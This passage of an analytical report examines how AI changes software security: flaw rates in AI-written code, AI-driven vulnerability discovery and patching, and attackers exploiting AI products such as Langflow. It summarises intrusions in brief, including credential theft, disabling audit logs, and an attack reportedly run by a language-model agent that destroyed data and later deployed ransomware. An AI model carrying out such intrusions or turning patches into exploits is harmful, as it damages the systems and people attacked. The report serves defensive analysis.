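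Zhao estimates from projects like OpenClaw that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The table shows how this estimate changes the gap. It also shows the effect of counting only advisories for which the project had a fix to trace, which were 24% of the total in the later count.

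| Basis | AI share of advisories | Commit share divided by advisory share |
|---|---|---|
| 74 cases, all advisories | 0.17% | 24 |
| Five times as many cases | 0.84% | 4.7 |
| Ten times as many cases | 1.7% | 2.4 |
| 78 cases, only advisories with a fix | 0.69% | 5.8 |
| The same, with five to ten times as many cases | 3.5% to 6.9% | 1.2 to 0.6 |

Zhao's correction alone leaves a gap of 2.4 to 4.7. The correction in the last row would close the gap, but it may correct for some of the same missing cases twice. The 74 cases include commits by other AI tools, and adding those tools' commits to the 4% as well would widen the gap in every row.

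Another part of the gap probably comes from the delay before people find flaws. Most advisories from 2025 concern code from earlier years, when AI tools wrote very little. In OpenBSD, the median flaw survived for at least 2.6 years. If people found flaws at a steady rate with that median, they would find only about 12% of them within six months of the code being written.

The delay between writing code and finding its flaws could explain the entire 24-fold gap, even if the project missed no cases. Suppose Claude Code's share of new code rose steadily from zero to 4% over one year, the total amount of new code per year stayed the same, and people found flaws in all code at the OpenBSD rate. If Claude Code's code were exactly as flawed as everyone else's, it would account for only about 0.17% of that year's advisories, which happens to match the share the project confirmed.

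If the model and Zhao's correction were both right, AI code would have five to ten times as many flaws as other code. But the model probably exaggerates the delay, because researchers search popular new projects quickly, and OpenClaw received its 300 advisories while still very new. On the other hand, many of the commits in the 4% belong to publicly visible personal experiments, and nobody files an advisory for a program that only its author uses. Depending on these assumptions, the 74 cases are consistent with AI code being safer than other code, equally safe or less safe.

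The cases still show that AI tools have introduced serious flaws into software that people use. Zhao also warns that models tend to repeat the same mistakes, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one AI-written program can search thousands of others for it. Code with many copies of a few flaws could therefore be more dangerous than code with the same number of flaws that are all different.

### How much more code is there?

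*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose management had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that developers later reverted (undid) did not rise.

The stable share of changes reverted is some reassurance about quality, but twice as many changes still means about twice as many reverts. It is also weak evidence about security, because developers usually revert a change when something stops working, and a flaw like the one in Vyper leaves everything working normally until somebody attacks it.

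Less of the extra code reaches users than these figures suggest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. The table multiplies three growth rates by three possible changes in density, and its last two columns come from the CodeQL results of Mao and colleagues.

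| Growth in code | Density 20% lower | Density of all alerts (26% lower) | Density of high-risk alerts (1% lower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (releases) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 times (pull requests) | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 2.8 times (coding activity) | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Each cell shows the number of new flaws or alerts relative to the number without AI. If code output doubles, the number of high-risk alerts doubles too, because their density is almost unchanged. At 1.3 times the output, a 20% or 26% drop in density would keep the total about level.

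The growth rates only approximate growth in lines of code. Mao and colleagues found that commits with AI code were smaller than others, so twice as many changes may mean less than twice as much code. However, a release might contain more code than before, which would make the 30% too low. A company that runs its own website can also expose new code to attackers every day without publishing anything counted as a release.

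The Register cites an estimate that Claude Code added 30.7 billion lines to public repositories in 90 days. At the density Mao and colleagues measured, that much code would produce about 16 million high-risk alerts. Most of the code is probably in programs that hardly anyone runs, and some replaces older code that had its own flaws. But if the mail program's vendor ships twice as many features to the same customers, those customers also get any new flaws the vendor doesn't find first.

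## How much exploitable surface does AI remove?

The vendor can also use AI to search for those flaws, and for older ones that people have missed. Published vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, at least partly because of such searches. But a flaw stays exploitable on each machine until someone installs a fix, and most published figures cover only the steps before installation.

### From a finding to an installed fix

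Suppose an AI tool finds that the decompression package in the mail assistant writes outside its own memory when it opens a damaged file. Someone has to confirm the flaw and report it to the package's maintainer, who has to write a patch. The PDF extractor and then the mail program have to include the patch before users can install it. If 4,000 of the assistant's 10,000 users have installed the update, an attacker can still use the flaw against the other 6,000.

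Anthropic publishes figures for the early steps. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, in which selected partners search their own software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic also uses the model to search open-source projects. By May it had found 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows how far the findings of all its models had got by 2 November:

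| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review, so the rows are not a strict sequence. Maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and the dashboard does not track how many users have installed those patches.

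The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so most of them are probably real bugs. But the confirmed total includes previously reported bugs and bugs in code that attackers can't usually reach, so it overstates how much exploitable surface the searches could remove. Maintainers can also be stricter than the firms. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. They rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

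VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. Those listed on Anthropic's dashboard are mostly in long-established software such as LibreOffice, Wireshark and OpenSSL. None is in an agent framework, though more CVEs will appear as disclosure periods end. So far, the programme has probably done more to secure the kind of code in the old mail program than the kind the assistant adds.

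### Which increases are AI's work?

*Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports that 89,749 CVEs were published from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, so confirmed AI finds account for only about 4% of the increase.

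AI's true share is probably much larger, because most records don't name any tool. The number of CVEs that vendors published for their own products grew 2.8-fold in 2026, although between 2019 and 2025 it had never grown more than 1.3-fold in a year. The vendors had access to this code all along, so better tools are a likely explanation. The evidence varies between organisations:

| Organisation | Increase | AI's part |
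|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | 423 Firefox security fixes in April 2026, up from 20–30 a month in 2025 | Confirmed for about 345 |
| Microsoft | 622 fixes in July 2026, up from 206 in June | AI use confirmed, share unclear |
| Google Chrome | CVEs up 563% by mid-May 2026 | Suspected |
| GitHub | CVEs up 476% by mid-May 2026 | Likely, but spread over many reporters |

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives the most detail. It credits a first search with Mythos for finding 271 of the 423 flaws fixed in April. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third with Mythos, a third with other models and a third with older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program many odd inputs to see whether it crashes. AI therefore accounts for about 345 of the finds, or 82%, and some of the outsiders may have used it too.

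Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity. One such flaw is rarely enough to take over Firefox, because an attacker usually also has to escape the sandbox that confines each website's code. Fixing these 180 flaws therefore removes fewer than 180 complete ways to attack a user.

The Chrome figure comes from Garrity's *The First CVE Wave* (2026). Garrity suspects that Google used Mythos and its own models but found no confirmation. Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026) reports 378 Chrome CVEs by mid-May, compared with 194 in all of 2025. A 563% rise to 378 implies only about 57 in the same part of 2025. Microsoft has said that its AI tool contributed to its May update, but CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) does not say how many of July's record 622 flaws AI found.

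A vendor can also raise its CVE count by changing how it counts. For Firefox 150, Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs under three CVEs. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory error it finds, so a similar batch could produce about a hundred times as many entries without making Firefox any safer.

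AI-found flaws seem to be at least as serious as others. Lbath and colleagues found that they were rated high or critical about as often as other flaws from the same issuers. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reported that a Google analysis found them more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. But attackers had used only 1.3% of the AI-found flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026.

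### Who fixes the flaws?

Whether anyone fixes a flaw seems to depend heavily on who finds it. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes, two of which predate AI discovery:

| Programme | How developers get the reports | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz (before AI) | From the project's own testing | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Google's Big Sleep | Selected reports from outside | 87 | 94% |
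| syzbot (before AI) | In bulk from outside | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Anthropic, with outside review | In bulk from outside | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk from outside | 3,216 | 5% |

Syzbot, an older tool that tests the Linux kernel, had about the same repair rate as Anthropic's reviewed reports, so bulk reports already had a low repair rate before AI. The comparison doesn't prove that the way a report arrives explains the difference in repair rates, because the programmes also differ in the age, severity and accuracy of their reports. Some of Anthropic's were only days old.

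Companies can fix their own code much faster. In May, Anthropic reported that customers had used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own software. Anthropic has since fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), though an "issue" may be much less serious than an exploitable flaw.

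Vendors are fixing the flaws that outsiders report hardly any faster than before. The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' findings to vendors and publishes the dates of each report and fix. Across 1,417 sampled advisories, vendors' median repair time stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, but this probably reflects the quickest repairs, because only 75 of the 530 flaws Anthropic had reported had patches by then.

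The work also takes developers away from other tasks. Firefox engineers now spend 27% of their effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*). Small projects have fewer people to spare. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, said in May that security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and were better than ever (quoted in Willison, 2026). Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

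Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days before it publishes details of serious flaws, starting in January 2027. If a maintainer takes 100 days to release a fix, as is typical for the Zero Day Initiative's reports, attackers could read about the flaw 70 days before the fix exists. The shorter deadline would reduce exposure only if it made maintainers fix flaws much faster.

### Do AI-written patches hold up?

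AI can also write the patches, which would help with the shortage of people. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found and patched flaws in open-source projects. The organisers had planted flaws in the projects, so Lbath and colleagues treat the results as a benchmark. Google's CodeMender has worked on real flaws. It checks whether each patch fixes the cause without breaking anything else, and by October 2025 open-source projects had accepted 72 of its fixes.

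On PatchEval, a 2026 benchmark of real CVEs, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81% to 84% of the flaws. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, fixed 80%. In real projects, maintainers merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet, a programme run by the security firm Trail of Bits. The merge rate is only a rough measure of patch quality, because maintainers may reject a patch for reasons other than security and may accept one that doesn't work.

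OpenAI reports that its partners undid only 0.53% of the fixes from its automated repair pipeline, the Defense Factory. This is good evidence that the patches rarely break software, but weaker evidence that they remove the flaws, because nobody may notice when a patch leaves a flaw open.

Patches written by people fail too. In an earlier study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. A similar audit of AI patches would show whether they do better. For the mail assistant, the result could also depend on the type of flaw, since repair agents have been much less successful at fixing flaws that involve malicious prompts.

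### Installation is still slow

Verizon's 2026 breach report, cited by Lbath and colleagues, found that organisations fully repaired only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, although these should get the most attention. Other research found that a patch for software on company computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines.

As a rough illustration, suppose organisations installed patches for Anthropic's reported flaws at Verizon's 26% rate. Since 12% of the flaws have been patched, the reports would so far have removed about 3% of the exposure from those flaws (0.12 × 0.26). The true figure could be quite different because the two rates describe different sets of flaws.

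Automatic updates speed up patching, but they can still take weeks. In a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, automatic updates took 27 days to reach half of the machines, compared with 41 days for manual updates. The mail program's vendor could protect every user at once by running the assistant on its own servers and updating it there, as Microsoft did when it fixed EchoLeak.

A published patch can increase the risk to users who don't have it yet, because attackers can work out the flaw from the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this with GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. Using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, the model built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases. An attacker would need about $1,000 worth of computing. Since September, Mozilla has released new versions more often,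 which shortens the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.

### Can developers run out of flaws to fix?

Even an installed fix does little good if a program has a nearly endless supply of similar flaws. The security researcher Dan Geer distinguished these dense flaws from sparse ones, where each repair noticeably reduces exposure.

The older evidence is mixed. Eric Rescorla found that people kept reporting flaws in two web servers, Apache and Microsoft's IIS, at a roughly steady rate, and he doubted that finding and fixing them improved security much. Ozment and Schechter found that reports of flaws in OpenBSD's original code declined over the years. These results don't necessarily conflict. Reports can stay steady while the number of remaining flaws falls, if more people search every year, and the decline in OpenBSD was only in its original code, while new code kept adding flaws.

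A simple model shows how finding flaws and adding them interact. If developers remove a fixed share of the remaining flaws each year, the number of flaws settles where removals equal additions:

remaining flaws = flaws added per year ÷ share removed per year

Suppose the mail program gains 16 flaws a year, as in the earlier example with a coding model. If its engineers remove 10% of the remaining flaws each year, the number settles at 16 ÷ 0.1 = 160. If AI helps them remove 40%, it settles at 40, a reduction of three-quarters. It never reaches zero while the vendor keeps adding flawed code. But if the engineers can repair only ten flaws a year, however many they find, the total grows by six every year, and better discovery alone doesn't help.

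*Vulnerability Abundance* offers a proof that a single program can have infinitely many vulnerabilities. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos wrote a 622-line C program with 11 deliberate flaws. Each time the program runs, it writes a new module with five more flaws, including a command injection and a buffer overflow. After k runs it has 11 + 5k flaws, so the total has no upper limit if the program can run forever.

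In the proof, flaws multiply only because the program keeps adding code, so the proof doesn't show that repairing an ordinary program is futile. Deleting the part that writes modules would stop the growth immediately. Even without that change, the number of flaws is finite at any moment, and their density levels off because each module is about the same size.

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos anticipate the objection that deliberate flaws are not evidence about programmers' mistakes, and reply that the proof requires only that flaws exist, whatever their origin. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but the theorem doesn't estimate how many flaws the mail program has, which its vendor needs to know. The closest real case is a team whose coding model adds modules faster than anyone can search them for flaws.

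### Do repeated searches find less?

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mythos later found 271, and Mozilla titled its announcement of them *The zero-days are numbered*. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before a fix exists.) An OpenAI model has since found 81 more, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

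The latest number is lower than 271, but the searches used different models and probably different amounts of effort. They show that a new model can find flaws an earlier one missed, but they are weak evidence of how many remain. Firefox 159 still had 167 security fixes in October, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). The headline credits OpenAI's tools with all 167, about twice the total OpenAI gave a week later.

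Repeating a search with the same tool gives a cleaner comparison, but the number of new findings can fall even when the code has just as many flaws. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical AI scans of one version of Pillow, a Python image library. The second scan added about 32 findings, the third about 18, and later scans fewer still, although nobody had repaired anything between scans. The scanner also had no rules for some types of flaw, so more scans would never have found those.

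One scan is not enough either. Of the 243 findings from all ten scans of Pillow, 55 appeared in only one. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) reports a similar test with five identical scans of JavaScript code. When models found a flaw that Snyk's scanner had already reported, they found it in all five scans 85% of the time. Nearly half of their other findings appeared in only one scan. Some of those are probably false alarms, but others may be real flaws that a single scan would usually miss.

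The overlap between two independent searches gives a better estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose two searches each find 40 flaws, with 20 in common. The second search found half of the first one's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which makes the total about 80. If the searches had only two flaws in common, the estimated total would be 40 × 40 ÷ 2 = 800. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same easy flaws.

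Different people seem to be finding the same flaws more often. Before AI searches were common, one study estimated that other people rediscovered only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. etn.se's *New problem* reports that maintainers may now receive reports of the same flaw several days in a row, and in October three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks.

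VulnCheck also counts 1,670 duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, up from two in September, and suggests that other people had found and fixed these flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding of a bug that Anthropic's own searches had already found. By that definition, the duplicates show that Anthropic's searches overlap, though one bug can also cause several different crashes.

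More overlap makes each repair more valuable, because an attacker with a similar model would probably have found the same flaw. This weakens Rescorla's doubt even if many flaws remain. If the mail program has 160 flaws but current models can find only 30, fixing those 30 would stop most attackers who rely on such models, at least until a better model comes out.

Stenberg argues in *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026) that if tools have found nearly all the old flaws, newly reported vulnerabilities should mostly be in recent code and developers should have fewer bugs to fix. By April the number of fixes in curl had not fallen. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg writes that earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes. Mythos then reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and curl's team accepted one. This could mean serious flaws in curl are becoming scarce, though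 the high rate of credible reports later that month is a reason for caution.

Across other software, Lbath and colleagues found no sign that old flaws were running out. From July to October 2026, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old at 6 to 11 times the 2025 monthly rate. One would also expect this rise early in a large search of a limited supply, so the test will be whether reports fall once search effort levels off.

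### Removing flaws without finding them

Developers can also make a whole type of attack impossible. Some researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering prototypes, which are objects that other JavaScript objects inherit from. Mozilla locked these prototypes by default instead of fixing each case. When its engineers later read the logs of their AI searches, they saw many failed attempts to escape this way, so the change had removed exploitable surface even against a strong model.

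Deleting unused code has a similar effect. Lbath and colleagues cite work that removed 50% to 85% of the Linux kernel's attack surface by leaving out features a particular system didn't need. In the remote-login program OpenSSH, one vendor used a language model to help remove a fifth of the code that a stranger can reach before logging in.

AI can also translate old C code into Rust, which would prevent most memory errors in that code, as Rust has in Android's new code. So far, published translations into safe Rust have covered programs and libraries of a few thousand lines at most. The assistant's decompression package might be small enough, but nobody has shown that the method works on a program as large as the 200,000-line mail program. A translation can also introduce errors if the Rust version behaves differently from the original, and it would keep any command injection the original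 had.

A proof of correctness can rule out errors that tests would miss. One vendor reports that AI produced proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, showing that no input up to a certain size would crash the code. This guarantee is useful for a package that opens strangers' files, though a longer file could still crash it. The proofs don't cover flaws that cause no crash, such as a missing permission check.

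To prove more than the absence of crashes, someone has to write a precise description of what the program should do. On one benchmark, models did poorly at producing the code, the description and the proof together, though newer models may already do much better. Most failures in programs with such proofs have occurred where the programs connect to unproved code. In the mail assistant, that would include the point where the model's output reaches the tools.

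## Are attackers exploiting the AI layer?

Attackers are exploiting agent frameworks and other AI software, and reports of such attacks became more common in 2026. But these products still account for a small share of known exploited vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 vulnerabilities for which evidence of attacks first appeared between January and June. Of these, 28 (5.7%) were in AI products and about a third were in content management systems, many of them in WordPress plug-ins.

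The 28 flaws were in tools for building models, platforms that spread work across many machines, gateways to several companies' models, agents, and workflow automation tools. The products include LiteLLM, OpenClaw, n8n, Flowise and Langflow. Some of the other products, such as Ollama, which runs models on a user's own hardware, are not strictly scaffolding, so the count for scaffolding alone would be lower.

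VulnCheck itself saw attacks on 10 of the 28 flaws in AI products (36%), using decoys that are real, vulnerable installations. The evidence for the other 18 comes from other organisations. VulnCheck saw attacks on 51 of the 467 flaws in other products (11%). The difference in rates probably reflects where the company put its decoys, since it set some up specifically to watch attacks on Langflow.

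The total also depends on who monitors for attacks. Patchstack and Wordfence, two companies that protect WordPress sites, were the first to report exploitation of 90 of the 495 flaws. If nobody monitors agent servers as closely, the figure of 28 is too low.

### The attacks on Langflow

Langflow lets people build agents by connecting blocks on a screen. Before 2026, researchers knew of attacks on only one of its flaws. By mid-August they knew of attacks on 11 more, according to *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity). Seven of the 11 entered VulnCheck's catalogue in the first half of the year, so Langflow probably accounts for a quarter of the 28 AI flaws.

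Reiter and colleagues describe two break-ins on their Langflow decoys. One attacker got in on 20 May, eight days after the decoy went online, by using a path traversal flaw in file uploads to plant a file and run code. Over the next ten days, they installed remote-access software and a script that searched for credentials, and set up an hourly task to keep their access. The credential script ran for about 20 seconds and sent what it found to the attacker's server. The decoy had automatic login switched on, so a better-configured server might have stopped this attack.

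Another attacker got in on 22 April through CVE-2025-3248, a flaw that lets anyone run code on the server by sending it a specially written web request. They started mining cryptocurrency on 29 May and switched off the machine's audit log on 10 June. They then used a different Langflow flaw to install more software, scanned the internet for other targets and moved on to another machine. The intrusion lasted about nine weeks.

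Both attackers got in through ordinary coding errors, so neither had to trick a model. The AI product mattered mainly because of what its server held. VulnCheck thinks the attackers it saw on Langflow were probably after credentials for services such as OpenAI and Claude. If the mail assistant ran on Langflow, its server might also hold the token for the user's mailbox, and an attacker who stole it could read the mail without prompting the model.

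The decoys recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks through three Langflow flaws. One automated script can attack the same decoy thousands of times, so this total doesn't measure the number of attackers or victims. Reiter and colleagues also found hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers on the internet.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *JadePuffer* (2026) describes a more destructive attack that also began with CVE-2025-3248. The attacker took cloud and AI-provider credentials from a public Langflow server, moved through poorly protected storage and destroyed production data. Sysdig, the security company that discovered the attack, believes a language-model agent carried it out rather than a person. After Sysdig published its findings in July, the attacker returned to the same server with ransomware that targeted about 180 file types, including trained models and the databases that agents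 search. CVE-2025-3248 had been in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities for over a year.

Attacks on Langflow continued into the autumn. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) reports that 275 internet addresses tried to exploit a flaw that could reveal the key that signs Langflow's login tokens in a single request, between 19 and 31 August. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* describes attacks on another flaw about seven months after its January disclosure. In October, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported attempts to exploit a critical flaw that lets attackers run code remotely.

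### Why 28 of 495 is not a risk rate

The share of AI servers in use that attackers broke into would measure how risky AI products are. The 28 and the 495 count flaws instead, so a flaw used against one server counts the same as one used against 50,000. AI products could have few exploited flaws because they are secure, because few people run them, or because researchers have published few of their flaws.

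AI software's share of exploited flaws can be compared with its share of all published flaws. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers tracked more than 1,500 new vulnerabilities in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026. Half were in agent orchestration frameworks such as Flowise and Langflow. Google's other figures imply about 61,000 new CVEs of all kinds in that period, so AI software had about 2.5% of the new CVEs but 5.7% of the flaws VulnCheck counted as exploited.

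On this rough comparison, attackers were about twice as likely to exploit a flaw in AI software as a flaw in general. Without Langflow's seven flaws, AI products would still account for 4.3% of those exploited, so Langflow explains only part of the difference. But Google and VulnCheck may define AI software differently, and their figures cover different months. VulnCheck's decoys may also have detected attacks that nobody would have noticed on other kinds of product.

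Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* is more reassuring. The security company tracks more than 1,250 CVEs in AI products and found "exploit evidence" for 4.2% of them. That evidence can include a published demonstration or a high predicted risk, so the share with real attacks is probably smaller. However, Expel's counts for individual products look incomplete. It lists exactly three CVEs with exploit evidence for nine of its ten products, and discusses the "top three" for each. For Langflow, it lists six out of 121, while VulnCheck has evidence of real attacks on 12, or about one in ten.

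The number of servers in use is harder to find. Censys (2026), which scans the internet and sells the results, found that exposed AI infrastructure grew 63% in nine months. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) gives the totals as 164,088 servers in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026. Of these, 113,926 ran n8n, which connects AI models to other services and stores the credentials for them. Censys could read the software version on 89% of the n8n servers, and 76% of those, about 77,000, ran a release with at least one critical flaw. Some of them may have settings that prevent an attack.

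In these totals, content management systems had about six times as many exploited flaws as AI products. But it seems very likely that they run on more than six times as many exposed servers, and if so, AI products had more exploited flaws per server. This doesn't show which kind of server attackers break into more often.

Other scans give very different totals:

| Count | Result | Main difficulty |
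|---|---|---|
| Servers with AI-related software, July 2026 (Hinton) | 267,915 | Exposure does not prove that a server is vulnerable |
| AI endpoints found by Mysterium VPN (Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*) | 36,769 | The total is about a seventh of Censys's |
| MCP services, late April 2026 (Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026)) | 12,520 | Censys had been scanning for only four days |
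| Ollama services, 2025 (Censys' *Ollama Drama*) | About 10,600 | Censys first had to remove likely decoys |

The count of MCP services had passed 21,000 by 6 May, but much of that rise probably came from the scanner finding servers that already existed. Decoys also make the number of servers in use look too high. VulnCheck's Langflow decoys, for example, could appear in someone else's scan as exposed AI servers.

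Scans also miss agents that run inside a company's network. *AI Agents Now the Enterprises Fastest Growing Exposed Attack Surface* (Palmer, 2026) cites research by the security company BeyondTrust that found a 466.7% rise in active AI agents at businesses in a year. Even the 63% rise in exposed servers is far faster than the growth of older kinds of system, such as industrial control systems, whose exposure grew by only 4% according to *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026). With growth this fast, attacks on AI software could rise by half without any one server becoming more likely to be attacked.

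An attacker may not need a flaw. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) explains that any client can reach an Ollama server that is open to the internet, and that the server's interface lets users run, download, copy and delete models. Someone who does this on a stranger's server is using a product feature, so the abuse may never appear in a catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. A prompt injection that has no CVE may also never appear there.

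### Is exploitation rising?

VulnCheck and Google both find that attackers are exploiting more flaws, but they disagree about how fast the number is growing. VulnCheck found 10% more exploited flaws than in the previous half-year, while the number of CVEs rose 45%. Google found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, while monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

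| | VulnCheck | Google, as reported by Markovic |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws in 2026 | 495 in six months | 141 in eight months |
| Average per month | 83 | 18 |
| Earlier figure | About 450 in the previous half-year | 127 in 12 months |
| Change in monthly average | 10% higher | 67% higher |
| Which flaws count | Flaws of any age, if the first evidence of attacks is from this period | Flaws both disclosed and exploited in this period |

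VulnCheck's total is larger than Google's partly because it includes old flaws. Of its 495 flaws, 148 had been public for more than a year before the first evidence of attacks, and 55 for more than four years. For example, a Langflow flaw with a 2024 CVE number entered VulnCheck's catalogue in August 2026, but wouldn't count towards Google's total for this year. VulnCheck also draws on many more reports about small products such as WordPress plug-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group based its count of zero-days in 2025 on its own research and public reports it considered reliable, and acknowledges that it may have missed some.

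Google's rule also slightly undercounts 2026 relative to 2025. A flaw disclosed in January 2025 had 12 months to be attacked and counted, while one disclosed in January 2026 has had only eight. The true rise on Google's measure is therefore probably more than 67%. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (Woollacott, 2026) gives the monthly averages as 10.5 and 18, a rise of about 71%, although its subheading says "almost 100%".

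The rise in Google's count of exploited flaws comes entirely from those it considers most dangerous. According to Markovic, attackers used 75 flaws that Google rated High Risk between January and August, compared with 28 in all of 2025. If those are part of the totals above, other exploited flaws stayed at about eight a month. Google's researchers suggest that AI may be helping attackers study published patches and build attacks from them, since the number of flaws exploited before a patch existed rose more slowly, from eight a month to 11.

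The two accounts may therefore describe much the same change. Google's increase of seven flaws a month would be 42 in half a year, close to VulnCheck's increase of about 45. The rise is proportionally larger in Google's data because its list is shorter. However, VulnCheck found no increase in the number of flaws that attackers used within a month of disclosure. That number should have risen if attackers were turning patches into attacks much faster.

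VulnCheck gives no AI total for the previous half-year, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from AI products. AI flaws could account for at most 28 of the 45 additional flaws. Langflow, which had no newly exploited flaws in the second half of 2025, accounts for seven.

VulnCheck and Google both report that the share of published flaws that attackers exploit has fallen. VulnCheck puts it at 1.4%, down from 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Google puts it at 0.23% for 2026. The share can fall without any drop in attacks if researchers publish more flaws.

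VulnCheck sells data about exploitation, so it benefits if customers believe that free catalogues are inadequate. It points out that CISA had listed only 12 of the 61 flaws its decoys saw attackers use. The Langflow dates support this criticism. CISA listed two of the 12 Langflow flaws 118 and 157 days after VulnCheck did, and had listed only six of them by mid-August. But VulnCheck also concludes that the danger from AI-assisted discovery has been "overhyped", which would not obviously help it sell more data.

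### Are AI-found flaws more likely to attract attacks?

VulnCheck also examined 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI, most of them in ordinary software. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), which VulnCheck regards as close to the overall rate of 1.4%. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 0.7% and 2.2%.

The two percentages are not quite comparable. The 1.4% is the number of newly exploited flaws, including very old ones, divided by the number of CVEs published in the same half-year. The 1.3% is the share of AI-found flaws, most of them recent, that attackers have exploited. VulnCheck's figures imply that attackers had exploited between 0.5% and 1.0% of all flaws published in the first half of 2026, so they may have exploited AI-found flaws somewhat more often than other new ones. That would fit Google's finding that more of the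 AI-found flaws let an attacker run code remotely. But some of the AI-found flaws may date from before 2026, which would have given attackers longer to exploit them.

An AI research agent called Hacktron found one of the exploited flaws, which was in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. A group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure. Five more groups were exploiting it by the end of the first week, according to Markovic.

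The 1.3% will probably rise, because attackers often start using a flaw long after its disclosure. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from a CVE's publication to evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Many of the AI-found flaws had been public for less than 80 days when VulnCheck counted them.

Figures from the security company Rapid7 suggest a shorter delay, with 71% of vulnerability exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 starting within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). In VulnCheck's data for the first half of the year, only 39% of exploited flaws had evidence of attacks within a month. The gap is too wide to come from faster attacks alone, so the two companies are probably counting different sets of flaws. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend,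 2026) reports that AI appeared in 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked, but this figure may include attackers' use of AI as well as attacks on AI software.

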